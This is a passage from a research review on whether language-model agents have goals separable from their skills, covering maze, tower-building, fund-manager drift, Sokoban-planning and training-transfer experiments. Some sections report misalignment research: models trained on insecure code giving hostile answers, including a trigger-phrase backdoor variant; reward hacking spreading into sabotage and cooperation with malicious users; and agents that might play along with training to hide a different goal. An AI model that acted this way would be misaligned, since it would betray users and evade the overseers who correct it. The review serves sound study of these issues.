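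*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) reports a related test on models of up to 32 billion parameters and two models available through their developers' online services. The test changed the information that should determine the action and checked whether the choice followed. In one experiment, both online models always chose correctly when they saw only this information, but it contained the code for the correct action, so they could have copied it. When Jia supplied the information from a different event, one model followed it in 96 percent of cases and the other in 53 percent. Obedience to whatever instruction is present could explain these results, so they are weak evidence about whether the models had goals.

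### Skills that a larger task fails to call up

An agent can fail at a goal because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They tested models on parts of a task, estimated how well each model would do if it used those abilities fully, and compared this with its actual result:

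GD = (R_agent − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

R_agent is the agent's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_able is the agent's estimated result if it fully used its abilities. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high. Two blocks picked at random give a tower averaging 15 centimeters. If a model's measuring skill would let it reach 17 centimeters and it reaches 16.5, its score is 0.75.

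The blocks' heights were unknown, and each measurement contained random error, so careful models had to measure the same block several times. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating a block's height was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and then built its towers without doing so. Longer conversations did not explain the drop in performance. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still fell far short of its estimated ability.

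These results favor the bundled model if a request for a height triggers careful measuring more strongly than a need for accurate heights does. But a factored agent might have another goal, such as giving short answers or finishing quickly. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to do both. A small error also matters less when it only affects which blocks the model selects, so a planner has less reason to keep measuring. Researchers could test these explanations by deducting a known amount from the agent's reward for each measurement and varying the reward for a taller tower. A planner should measure more when the reward for height rises, even if it isn't asked for a precise height.

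The models' ranking was fairly similar across four tasks and roughly matched how persistently most of them rebuilt a fallen tower. This suggests that models differ in a general willingness to make an effort, which is easier to explain with one motive shared across situations than with a separate motive for each.

The score assumes that abilities carry over from one task to another. If they don't, a low score could mean that the larger task failed to trigger a skill, not that the agent cared too little about the result. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before. Everitt and colleagues could not systematically test models that reason at length before answering, because those models often made up the environment's replies.

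### Useless keys and internal maps

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to navigate mazes written as text. The model saw the whole maze and chose one step at a time. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and mazes with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. Unlike the simulated mouse that had learned to favor the top-right corner, this agent showed no clear bias toward a place or direction. That fits the factored model, although the mouse had trained in mazes with cheese near one corner and GPT-OSS-20B had no comparable training.

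Keys influenced the agent more. When a door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of trials, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67 percent of trials.

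Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not always suppress this association. The result fits a mixed model, but the evidence is modest. Only about 3 percent of the agent's moves in the maze without a door were mistakes, so the 75 percent figure covers only a small part of its behavior. Also, when two routes are equally short, a planner can choose the one with the key without taking a longer path.

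Arghal and colleagues also looked for a map of the maze inside the model. A small neural network trained on GPT-OSS-20B's activations identified what occupied each square with about 70 percent accuracy. Its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. The researchers then checked the agent's mistakes against this imprecise map. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right if the map had been accurate. This supports the view that some apparent failures come from a faulty picture of the maze, but it is not decisive, because one or two of the four possible moves are usually correct and many random moves would therefore also agree with the map.

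After the model reasoned about its next step, the accuracy of the maps fell from 75 to 60 percent, but its next move could be decoded from the activations more accurately, up from 41.5 to 66.5 percent. The activations contained more information about longer sequences of moves before reasoning, but even then a decoder predicted the next five moves correctly only 7 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for random guessing.

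None of this identifies a goal slot. The researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a maze where the goal or the agent was elsewhere. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the text describing the maze or just before the answer. Replacing a single layer at the points where their classifiers could decode the map had no effect. In any case, moving the represented goal would change the model's information about the maze, but not necessarily its values, as with channel 55 in the mouse's network.

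### Returning to an earlier goal

A goal can stay the same while the history before a decision changes. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with simulated fund managers whose main goal was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. They instructed each model to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards that goal, and then return to reducing emissions. Once the fund had reached a target size, the model should have sold its high-emission shares and bought cleaner ones.

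The researchers compared each model's investments with those the same model made without this history. If a model put 80 percent of its available money into suitable shares without the history but only 60 percent after the profit phase, its score for drift through actions was 0.2. A separate score measured how many unsuitable shares it failed to sell.

Drift increased with the length of the profit phase, though models differed greatly. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, and it failed to sell a few of the old shares only in the hardest conditions. In general, models were more likely to keep unsuitable shares than to buy new ones.

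Arike and colleagues tested whether models drifted because the original instruction had become too distant in the text. They replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, the basic unit of text a model reads, and the models drifted much less in nearly every case. They then kept the messages to the model but replaced its replies with meaningless text. The more of these replies the text contained, the less reliably the model followed its goal afterwards, as if it were continuing the pattern. They consider this evidence only suggestive because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant.

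Another experiment swapped the models' histories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to make some unsuitable purchases when it continued GPT-4o mini's record, while GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude's. Most of the individual differences were again not significant, but both this result and the meaningless replies suggest that an agent's past actions can cue similar ones. This resembles a habit formed by repetition, except that the repetitions are in the text and have not changed the model's parameters.

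Habit alone does not explain all of the drift. At the end of some runs, the researchers asked the models what goal they were following. Models that drifted more were also more likely to name the wrong goal, and GPT-4o mini named the wrong one in a large majority of runs. The professor who walks to a closed door out of habit still knows where he wants to go, whereas GPT-4o mini's history seems to have changed the goal it reported as well as its actions. Its answer may also have been a continuation of the same pattern.

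Claude's success is easier to explain with the factored model, because a stable goal controlled its behavior after a long period of different work. The weaker language models' behavior fits a mixed model better. Arike and colleagues say that the test was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and advise against using it to compare future models.

### How far training spreads

In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 122 billion parameters on 363 long tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web searches. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests agents on problems from real software projects, rose from 20.5 to 26.3 percent. We would expect little improvement if skills depended on the situations in which an agent learned them.

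Its working methods also changed. It ran a formal test in 73.3 percent of attempts, up from 37.5 percent, added about a quarter as many lines of code, and repeated less of the information it had already looked up. Ritchie and colleagues attribute the improvement to better execution of long tasks, including choosing suitable subgoals, keeping track of the situation, remembering wider requirements and checking the results.

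This favors a reusable ability to pursue goals, as in the factored model. But a bundled agent could also have learned a rule such as "before finishing, check the result". Reaching the end of a piece of work would trigger the rule, and this happens in both offices and software projects. To predict how widely such a rule will apply, we need to know which situations the model treats as similar.

The evidence comes from one model and one training run, with no comparison group given as much software training. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on 3,000 successful attempts by another model, so it may have picked up general working methods from them. The researchers work at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data. They closely examined only tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterwards, of which 77 were software tasks. If both scores cover the same 731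 tasks, the net gain was only about 42, so the trained model must also have failed about 35 that it had previously solved. Examining those failures might show whether some old skills had become less available.

Training can also spread unwanted behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The resulting model sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave people. It gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions.

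This is hard to reconcile with the expectation that new influences stay close to the situations that formed them. It seems more likely that training altered a motive that many skills share. The meaning of the examples also mattered, since training on the same kind of code did not produce the broad change when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

Other results from the same study fit the bundled model better. The trained models behaved worse when they had to answer in a format resembling code. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. The resulting model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions on many topics when the prompt included the phrase, but behaved normally without it.

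Later work also supports both views. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that an internal pattern associated with a toxic character strongly controlled the behavior. Training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed the change. A single pattern with such wide effects resembles an adjustable motive, but it may select a whole character, including its style and assumptions as well as its aims.

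In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. The models also began attempting sabotage and cooperating with malicious users. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made them behave well in chat tests, but they still misbehaved when acting as agents, so the correction generalized less widely than the original misbehavior had. Telling models during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the wider misbehavior, although they still learned to cheat.

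Surface similarity is therefore a poor predictor of how far the effects of training spread. The bundled model can explain both wide and narrow spread if heuristics respond to abstract cues, such as "I am deceiving the user". But this explanation makes a prediction only if researchers identify the cues before testing. Otherwise, they can call any two situations similar after seeing the same behavior in both.

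### Prompted goals and standing values

The goal-swap test measures how well an agent follows a goal in its prompt. It provides much less evidence about a standing value, which affects the agent's choices even when no prompt mentions it. Suppose an agent's only standing value is to follow the user's instructions. Replacing "buy the item" with "return to the cart" changes the agent's information about what the user wants, but does not change that value. The agent could pass every goal-swap test even if no one could change its obedience without damaging its skills.

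Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, distinguish changes produced by the text of a conversation, which disappear in a new conversation, from changes in the model's parameters, which remain. The drift towards profit is the first kind. They classify the change in the models that Betley and colleagues trained on flawed code as the second. They also distinguish a change in what a model can do from a change in what it does when its abilities are intact.

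Two agents can respond in the same way despite such differences. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which people learned to fear a picture of a face. Some received a shock after seeing it, some watched another person receive one, and others were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it clearly. When it appeared too briefly to recognize consciously, only those who had received a shock or watched someone receive one reacted. By analogy, a model that has read a goal in its instructions and one that was trained to have a similar value might behave alike in ordinary tests but differ when the instruction is missing or hard to notice.

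Arike and colleagues and Everitt and colleagues both acknowledge that they tested only goals given in prompts. Standing values may still have influenced their results. Arike and colleagues found that messages appealing to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty were better at drawing models away from their assigned goal than messages that bluntly demanded a change. Developers commonly train models towards these three qualities. If that training produced standing values, the messages may have worked by bringing those values into conflict with the prompted goal.

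A test of standing values could start with two identical copies of a model. Researchers would train each copy to favor a different outcome by rewarding its choices, without naming the outcome in any instruction. In new conversations with no assigned goal, they would then give the copies unfamiliar tasks that allowed both outcomes. They would separately check whether each copy could still pursue either outcome when asked. If the copies remained equally capable but consistently chose differently, training would have changed a value without changing the skills that served it. If each copy favored its outcome only in situations resembling its training, or had become worse at pursuing the other, the bundled model would explain the result better.

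## Does growing competence separate goals from skills?

The networks in the maze and key-collecting experiments were small and had practiced a narrow range of tasks. Some researchers expect more capable agents to fit the factored model better, because an agent that faces many kinds of tasks needs a general way to work out what to do, which requires a goal.

### From varied tasks to a target

The argument starts from the claim that no list of heuristics can cover every case that varied tasks present. In chess, a player who gets a pawn to the far side of the board must replace it with a queen, rook, bishop or knight. "Take a queen" is almost always right, because the queen is the most powerful piece. But suppose the pawn reaches f8, with the enemy king on h7 and the enemy queen on d7. A knight on f8 would attack both, so the opponent would have to save the king and would usually lose the queen.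 A new queen would attack neither. We could add a rule for this case, and another for positions where a new queen would draw the game by leaving the opponent without a legal move, but more exceptions would follow. A player who can work out which piece helps to win doesn't need a separate rule for each exception.

The next premise is that a general search procedure is compact. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) gives the example of a path-finding algorithm that accepts any start and destination. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first look for a route to Sacramento, which is a smaller problem of the same kind. One procedure therefore replaces many stored routes. It needs fewer of a network's parameters than the routes would, which leaves more of them free to vary. More of the network's possible parameter settings then contain the procedure, so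 training is more likely to find one of them.

Wentworth expects trained systems to have general methods for producing heuristics, rather than to try every possible action. He also expects them to have some ready-made heuristics that depend on the environment but not on the goal. In a maze, for instance, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination. These heuristics are skills that don't include a goal, so finding many heuristics inside an agent would not by itself support the bundled model.

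Finally, a search needs a target, because a path-finder can't rank routes without a destination. The search must also accept different targets, since its target changes from Sacramento to Seattle as it works. This is the best reason to expect something like a goal slot in a capable agent. But the argument only establishes a slot for subgoals. It doesn't show why the agent is going to Seattle, or whether it would choose the same destination tomorrow in a different mood.

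### One fixed goal

A stronger claim is that a single permanent goal will control the search. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, nostalgebraist (2022) criticizes the assumption that advanced agents will be wrapper-minds, meaning general problem-solvers attached to an unchanging measure of value.

Defenders of fixed-goal agents argue that training pushes agents toward a fixed goal. Training changes an agent most when it performs badly. An agent that pursues a substitute for the rewarded goal will lose reward in some environment where the two goals require different actions, and training will correct it. If the environments are varied enough, only an agent that aims at the rewarded goal will avoid correction. A second goal would also use time and resources, which would reduce reward whenever these were scarce, so training should remove it too. A mouse trained in sufficiently varied mazes should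 end up looking for cheese in any maze, however strange, and lose interest in corners.

The defenders concede that a calculator needs no goal, and that heuristics are often faster than search and work just as well. They accept that shards are a real stage in an agent's development, and that development may stop halfway, as it has in people. They also expect that training will often instill a goal that only resembles the intended one.

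One objection is that an agent with a different goal could earn full reward if it understood its training and played along. This matters a great deal for AI safety but not for the choice between models, because such an agent's goal would still be separate from its skills. A more relevant objection is that training would also fail to correct a set of shards that did well on every training task. Even if only a fixed-goal agent were perfectly stable, small steps of training might not lead to one.

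Agents can also avoid correction by staying out of situations they handle badly. Suppose an agent comes to a fork in a path and has bad luck the first few times it goes left. It learns to go right, and so never discovers that the left path is better. Training changes the agent very little after that, although it has not learned the rewarded goal.

The phrase "varied enough" also makes the claim untestable unless its defenders specify in advance how much variety should be enough. Otherwise, if a mouse still prefers corners after training in a thousand kinds of maze, they can always reply that it needed more variety.

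Defenders of fixed goals answer such objections by appealing to limited memory. When tasks are too varied for an agent to store a heuristic for each, it has to devise new heuristics as it goes. Whatever devises them must be able to overrule old heuristics that have stopped working, and it needs a standard for judging the new ones, which on this view is the agent's fixed goal.

But a heuristic such as "in unfamiliar surroundings, stop and think" could start the search, and whichever motives, or shards, were active at the time could supply its target. nostalgebraist similarly regards human abilities as general tools that can serve many goals without one fixed goal controlling them. This reply seems right. It accepts that capable agents need general search and that search needs a target, and denies only that the target must always come from the same place.

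### Compact ways to choose a goal

Search saves memory by generating plans when an agent needs them, and an agent could save memory in the same way by generating goals to suit its situation. Defenders of fixed goals might answer that one goal is simpler to store than many, but that is not a reason to expect one fixed goal rather than a compact rule that chooses goals.

An agent that has trained on thousands of games and can win unfamiliar ones would try to checkmate its opponent in chess and to score in football. Defenders of fixed goals would call these local versions of a single goal, winning, which narrows to winning this match and then to making this move. Their critics reply that a procedure for generating goals is not itself a goal, and that the agent may care only about the goals the procedure produces.

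The two sides of this disagreement predict different behavior. Suppose the agent enters a new game that looks like a shooting game, and it reads in the rules that the first player to stand still for 30 seconds wins. If its goal is to win, it should stand still. If the sight of guns and colored teams gives it the goal of shooting the other team, it may start shooting even though it understands the rules.

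An animal's goals can have a common theme that the animal doesn't pursue. Hunger, thirst, fear of predators and care for offspring all tended to help an animal's ancestors spread their genes. But if an animal with only these motives somehow learned that it could clone itself, it would have no reason to do so, unlike an animal that wanted to spread its genes.

### What search costs

Search takes time, and learned responses are often good enough. Carlsmith argues that pressure to act quickly in a narrow range of conditions favors local heuristics. A bond trader with the right rules of thumb and a good feel for the market will often outperform one who reasons explicitly about every trade, though the same rules could fail badly in cryptocurrency trading. Carlsmith thinks this applies to every mind with limited resources and training, including very advanced AI systems.

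Even a capable agent should keep its heuristics, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose careful search earns 10 points per decision but loses 3 to the time it takes, for a net 7. A heuristic earns 9 in familiar conditions and nothing in unfamiliar ones. If 90 percent of decisions are familiar, an agent that always searches averages 7, and one that always uses the heuristic averages 8.1. An agent that uses the heuristic in familiar conditions and searches in unfamiliar ones averages 0.9 · 9 + 0.1 · 7 = 8.8. Better search would raise the last figure, but the heuristic would remain useful unless search also became much faster.

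This explains why planning and habit coexist, but it isn't yet an argument against separable goals. A planner can decide to make coffee and leave the hand movements to learned routines that would work just as well for making tea. The trader's rules about which bonds are underpriced could likewise serve different clients. The trader's feel for a good trade is different, because experience has tuned it to profit. If a client wanted to fund hospitals even at a loss, that feel would keep drawing the trader's attention to the wrong bonds.

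Carlsmith also acknowledges that people want AI systems to perform many kinds of task and adapt to new obstacles, which he regards as one of the strongest reasons to expect these systems to reason flexibly about how to achieve their goals. Winning one complicated game requires less flexibility. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, adapts to varied situations in ways that help it win, but he describes it as brittle in other respects.

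### Goal reductionism

Some critics, called goal reductionists, reject the question of where an agent's goal comes from. They hold that talk of goals is a way of classifying patterns in behavior. On this view, an agent learns many heuristics, and people may then say it has a goal if that summarizes what it does. Goal reductionists oppose what they call goal realism, the view that an agent's goal comes first and explains its behavior.

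They argue partly that being ready for any goal is inefficient, because an agent would have to keep a lot of knowledge its present goal doesn't require and forgo shortcuts that work only for that goal. Engineers also generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained, reusable parts. This is a good reason to doubt that agents will be ready for every possible goal. But a network trained as a whole can still develop distinct parts, and being ready for many goals is more worthwhile if the agent's tasks keep changing.

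The reductionists also argue that we can know a system's explicit objective and still know little about what it does. They imagine a hospital's planning system in which a language model proposes many plans for operations. A classifier trained on past cases estimates the chance that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If it considered enough plans, it would more likely exploit the classifier's errors than find a clever or sinister way to avoid lawsuits. For example, it might pick a plan in which staff clean the operating room forever and never operate.

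This is a useful warning against reading a system's goal from the label on one of its parts. But the imaginary system is more factored than almost any network in the experiments so far. Its u is the classifier's score, which is only loosely related to lawsuits. If engineers replaced the classifier with one that predicted recovery times, the same language model and selection procedure would serve a new objective, even if the plans were absurd again.

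Another of the reductionists' examples comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If most small black dots around a frog are flies, snapping at dots feeds it just as well as snapping at flies, so natural selection can't favor one aim over the other. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. The reductionists conclude instead that the frog's aim isn't precise enough to distinguish flies from dots. They may be right, but an imprecise aim could still be separate from the frog's skill at catching things with its tongue.

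Critics agree that goals reduce to simpler facts, but argue that those facts could be about mechanisms rather than behavior. Reductionists reply that a difference in goals would have no practical consequences if it didn't affect behavior in any possible scenario. The robot that works from an enormous table is a partial counterexample, because it behaves exactly like the factored robot but is much harder to redirect. A reductionist could count attempts to redirect the robots as further scenarios, but then internal structure matters, and experiments that edit a network are the way to study it.

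Goal reductionism offers a practical way to predict an agent's behavior from the patterns in its training data. Its defenders admit that this leaves open which patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations, the same situations where the factored and bundled models disagree.

### Competence requires knowledge of the world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove one part of the case for general abilities, that any agent competent at a rich enough set of goals must have learned how its environment works. They assume an environment with a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, in which the probabilities of an action's outcomes never change. The agent can always see its whole situation. It is given a goal, such as "reach the kitchen, then grip the ball, then return to the hall". A goal can also offer a choice between two or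 more such sequences. A goal's depth n is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(success of the best possible agent)

where δ is the failure rate it is allowed relative to the best agent. Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular situation has a particular result. Richens and colleagues prove that one can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

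|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.9 and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals of depth 51, the estimate is within about 0.063 of P, and at depth 501 it is within 0.02. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the possible error at depth 51 is about 0.007, which is larger than P itself, so the agent might know nothing about that event.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot's gripper closes successfully on a ball with probability 0.7. We ask the robot to try ten times, going back to the ball after each attempt. It can achieve its goal by succeeding either at most r times or more than r times, and the best robot picks whichever is more likely. When r is 6, it bets on more than six successes, which has a probability of about 0.65. When r is 7, it bets on at most seven, which has a probability of about 0.62. Its actions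 reveal which bet it chose, and the point where it switches shows that the gripper's success rate lies roughly between 0.64 and 0.74. More attempts narrow this range, but an imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which widens it. We could recover a complete world model by repeating the procedure for every action and result.

This doesn't work for an agent that only pursues immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy puts no useful limits on the probabilities.

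They also tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem implies that if a broadly competent agent consisted of heuristics, those heuristics would together have to contain general knowledge of the world. But the theorem concerns the information in a policy, and Richens and colleagues are clear that it doesn't show whether the agent uses a world model to plan. A table with a row for every combination of situation, history and goal would satisfy the theorem, and so would many heuristics that each held part of the knowledge.

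The theorem also leaves open whether goals are separable from skills, because the goals come from outside the agent. The agent is defined with a goal input that can change while the policy stays the same, so the theorem assumes a kind of flexibility that the factored model would explain. It doesn't show what the agent would pursue without an instruction, or why it follows instructions at all. The agent could still pass every test if its obedience came from one shard in the office and a different shard at home.

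Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Each requires two of the three to find the third, so the theorem doesn't remove the difficulty of inferring an agent's goal from its behavior.

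### A network that plans in Sokoban

Whether a network plans depends on its internal computation. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network's designers gave it no world model or planning algorithm, but they gave it a memory and let it run three rounds of computation before each move.

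Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict two things about each square: from which direction, if ever, the player would next step onto it, and in which direction, if ever, the player would next push a box off it. Each probe used the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network must have computed much of what it was going to do.

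The predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes the network began with an obvious route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one, or sent a box to a different target. When the researchers made the network wait five moves, the probes predicted its later behavior more accurately, as we would expect if it used the extra time to improve its plan.

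To test whether these plans controlled behavior, they built levels with a short solution and a longer one. They then added the probes' learned patterns to the network's activations, marking the short route as "never" and the first step of the long route as the one to take. An edit counted as successful if the network solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with random ones of similar size.

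| Layer edited | Player's route: learned pattern | Player's route: random pattern | Box's route: learned pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rate of random edits varied greatly, so some of them must have redirected the player quite often. The results for the box's route in the third layer are the most convincing, because random edits almost never worked there. The plans also appeared at about the point in training when the network began to benefit from extra time. Together, these results are good evidence that the network plans. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in one other game, but they leave open whether ordinary networks learn to plan in ordinary environments.

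The successful edits aren't yet evidence that the network's goal can be replaced. They changed the route the network took, but its aim was still to get all the boxes onto targets. Training had rewarded only that aim, so nothing encouraged the network to store it separately. The network's search may begin at the target squares, in which case the goal is part of the search procedure.

A better test would try to give the network a new goal, such as clearing every box off the targets. If one edit made it do this, and it still avoided trapping boxes and revised bad routes, its planning ability would be separable from its original goal. Making an empty square look like a target would not be enough, because that would change only the network's representation of the level, like the edits to the mouse's representation of where the cheese was.

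The study supports the narrower conclusion of the argument from search. The network can assign a box to one target and then reassign it to another, so its subgoals can be replaced even though its overall aim may not be replaceable.

### Whether shards would merge

An agent that begins with many situational motives might notice them and combine them into one goal. The main argument for this is that inconsistent motives waste opportunities. Suppose someone thinks mostly about her career at the office and her family at home. We can score each of her choices by how well it serves each concern.

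| Choice | Career | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Office: stay late | 3 | 0 |
| Office: leave on time | 2 | 4 |
| Home: ignore a short work call | 0 | 3 |
| Home: take the call | 4 | 2 |

If she considers only her career at the office and only her family at home, she stays late at the office and ignores the work call at home, which gives a total of 3 for her career and 3 for her family. If she gives both equal weight everywhere, she leaves on time and takes the call, and each total rises to 6. The change is therefore better for both her career and her family, and she could work this out if she were able to foresee her own behavior.

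But this doesn't settle what her single goal would be. Any fixed weight on her career between 0.2 and 0.8, with the rest on her family, leads to the same two choices. The weight would matter in other decisions, such as whether to move abroad for a promotion, and there her two concerns would favor different weights. Critics of fixed-goal agents argue that an agent whose concerns don't agree on such matters may keep its old arrangement. Even if her concerns do agree, she may still stay at the office when it's time to leave, because her career is again the stronger influence at that moment.

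If Pope and Turner are right that most shards are no more sophisticated than a thermostat, many may also be too simple to take part in such an arrangement. Reflection can also strengthen the wish to keep one's values open to change. Some people value being able to discover new things to care about, and would refuse to commit to a fixed goal even if it served their present values well.

People can act like fixed-goal agents for a time, such as while trying to earn their first million, but few do so all their lives. This is some evidence that heuristics don't inevitably merge into a fixed goal, though people have a limited ability to inspect or rewrite their own minds, and future AI systems may have more.

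A merger could be partial, because consistency doesn't require the same motives everywhere. Someone who wants solemnity at funerals and laughter at parties is consistent. A merger also wouldn't by itself separate goals from skills. An agent could have one consistent goal and still depend on categories and habits of attention that it developed for its earlier goals.

### Shared planning with situational motives

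These arguments point to a mixed model in which all motives share one world model and one ability to plan, while the situation determines which motives are active. We can write it as

a* = argmaxₐ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · Σᵢ wᵢ(c) · uᵢ(s′)

As in the formula for bidding shards, wᵢ(c) is how strongly the context c activates motive i. The new term uᵢ(s′) is how much that motive favors the result s′. Mature shards come close to this mixed model, in which the weights change with context but every motive uses the same world model T and the same search for the best action. If the weights were fixed, the agent would be factored. If each motive had its own world model and its own routines for acting, the agent would be bundled.

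Suppose the robot in the flat learned to want balls on the mat and also to keep its battery charged. While fetching a ball, it discovers that it can push open the balcony door. In the mixed model, it can use that route to reach its charger the same day. But if its owners train it to leave balls alone in the hall, this may weaken the motive only there, and the robot may still chase balls in the kitchen. An experimenter could therefore test separately whether knowledge and changes of motive carry over:

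| Model | A route learned for one purpose serves another | An outcome that loses its appeal in one situation loses it in others |
|---|---|---|
| Factored | Yes | Yes |
| Shared planning, situational motives | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Bundled | No | No |

In psychologists' mixed models of habit, a planner with a stable goal shares control with automatic responses. Here the planner pursues different goals at different times. Both kinds of agent can do the wrong thing in a familiar place, so either could have made the habitual errors that Guo and colleagues counted in household games. A wall in front of the wrong object, as with the mouse and the blue tile, would help distinguish them, because only an agent with a situational motive should look for a way around it.
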